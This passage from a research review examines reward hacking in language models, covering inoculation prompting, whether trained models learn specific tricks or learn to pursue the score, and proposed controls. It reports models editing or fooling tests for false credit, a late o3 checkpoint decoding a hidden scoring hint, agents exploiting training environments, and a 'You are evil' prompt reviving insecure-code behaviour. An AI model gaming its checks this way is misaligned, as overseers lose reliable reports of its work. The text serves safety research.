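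Even where inoculation works, it can tie bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to write insecure code. Inoculated models behaved well by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even a request for insecure code did so to some degree.

### When the fault lies in the specification

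A simpler reading of all these results is that a model does what earned reward and needs no motive to do it. If so, the remedy is a better scorer and a way for the model to report tasks it can't do honestly. Meek and colleagues attribute a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, largely to misconfigured training environments that a swarm of agents exploited for reward. The rate of hacked science solutions also fell across most model versions, so newer models don't necessarily game more.

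This reading is right about where gaming starts, but it doesn't settle how far the behaviour spreads afterwards. A developer needs to know that before deciding whether to repair only the scorer or to retrain the model too. The effect of inoculation is hard to explain with the simplest version of this reading, because the tests rewarded the same hacks whether or not the prompt permitted them, yet the models turned out differently. A defender can fairly reply that the prompt is part of the specification, and that permitting the hacks removes a contradiction between the prompt's instructions and what the scorer rewarded.

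The two accounts make different predictions about a model after training:

| Test | If it learned tricks | If it learned to pursue the score | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loopholes that the old tricks don't open | Little change in gaming | More gaming | More in GPT-OSS, little in Qwen 3 |
| New information about what the grader rewards | Little change in behaviour | Behaviour follows the grader | Followed the grader in late o3 checkpoints and the GPT-OSS hacker |
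| A scoring rule that the model has to find | It seldom looks | It looks | Late o3 decoded a hint, GPT-OSS and Kimi seldom searched |

These experiments still need a better control. Højmark and colleagues compared each hacker with the original model, not with a copy trained on the same tasks with sound tests. If that copy had an equally large grader gap, the gap would come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the loopholes. The o3 results have the same problem, because OpenAI has not published the scorers used in that run. Jose and Stastny included a version with the loopholes closed, so they have stronger evidence that gaming itself causes misconduct.

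Hardly any of this evidence comes from scorers that reward partial or lucky answers. The coding hackers, Anthropic's models and the reproductions all learned from tests they could edit, skip or fool, which gave them false credit. The eight-setting suite mixes false credit with other flaws, such as ratings that a model can influence by choosing who rates it. In *School of Reward Hacks*, no scorer gave any reward during training.

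The closest case to partial credit is one of four training games in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. The game rewarded summaries for the words they shared with a reference text, and models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful. IBM Research reports that exploits generally carried over from one game to another, and from one model to another trained on its outputs. It doesn't report how much of this transfer came from the word-overlap game.

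Training with partial and lucky credit may well teach something milder. Padding a solution or guessing an answer usually breaks no instruction, so if the account of inoculation is right, a model is less likely to associate it with misconduct. The model could still learn to attend to the scorer instead of the task. An experiment could train copies of one model on the same problems, scoring one copy with sound tests, one with marks for each step, one with marks for the answer alone and one with tests it can edit, then measure the grader gap in each.
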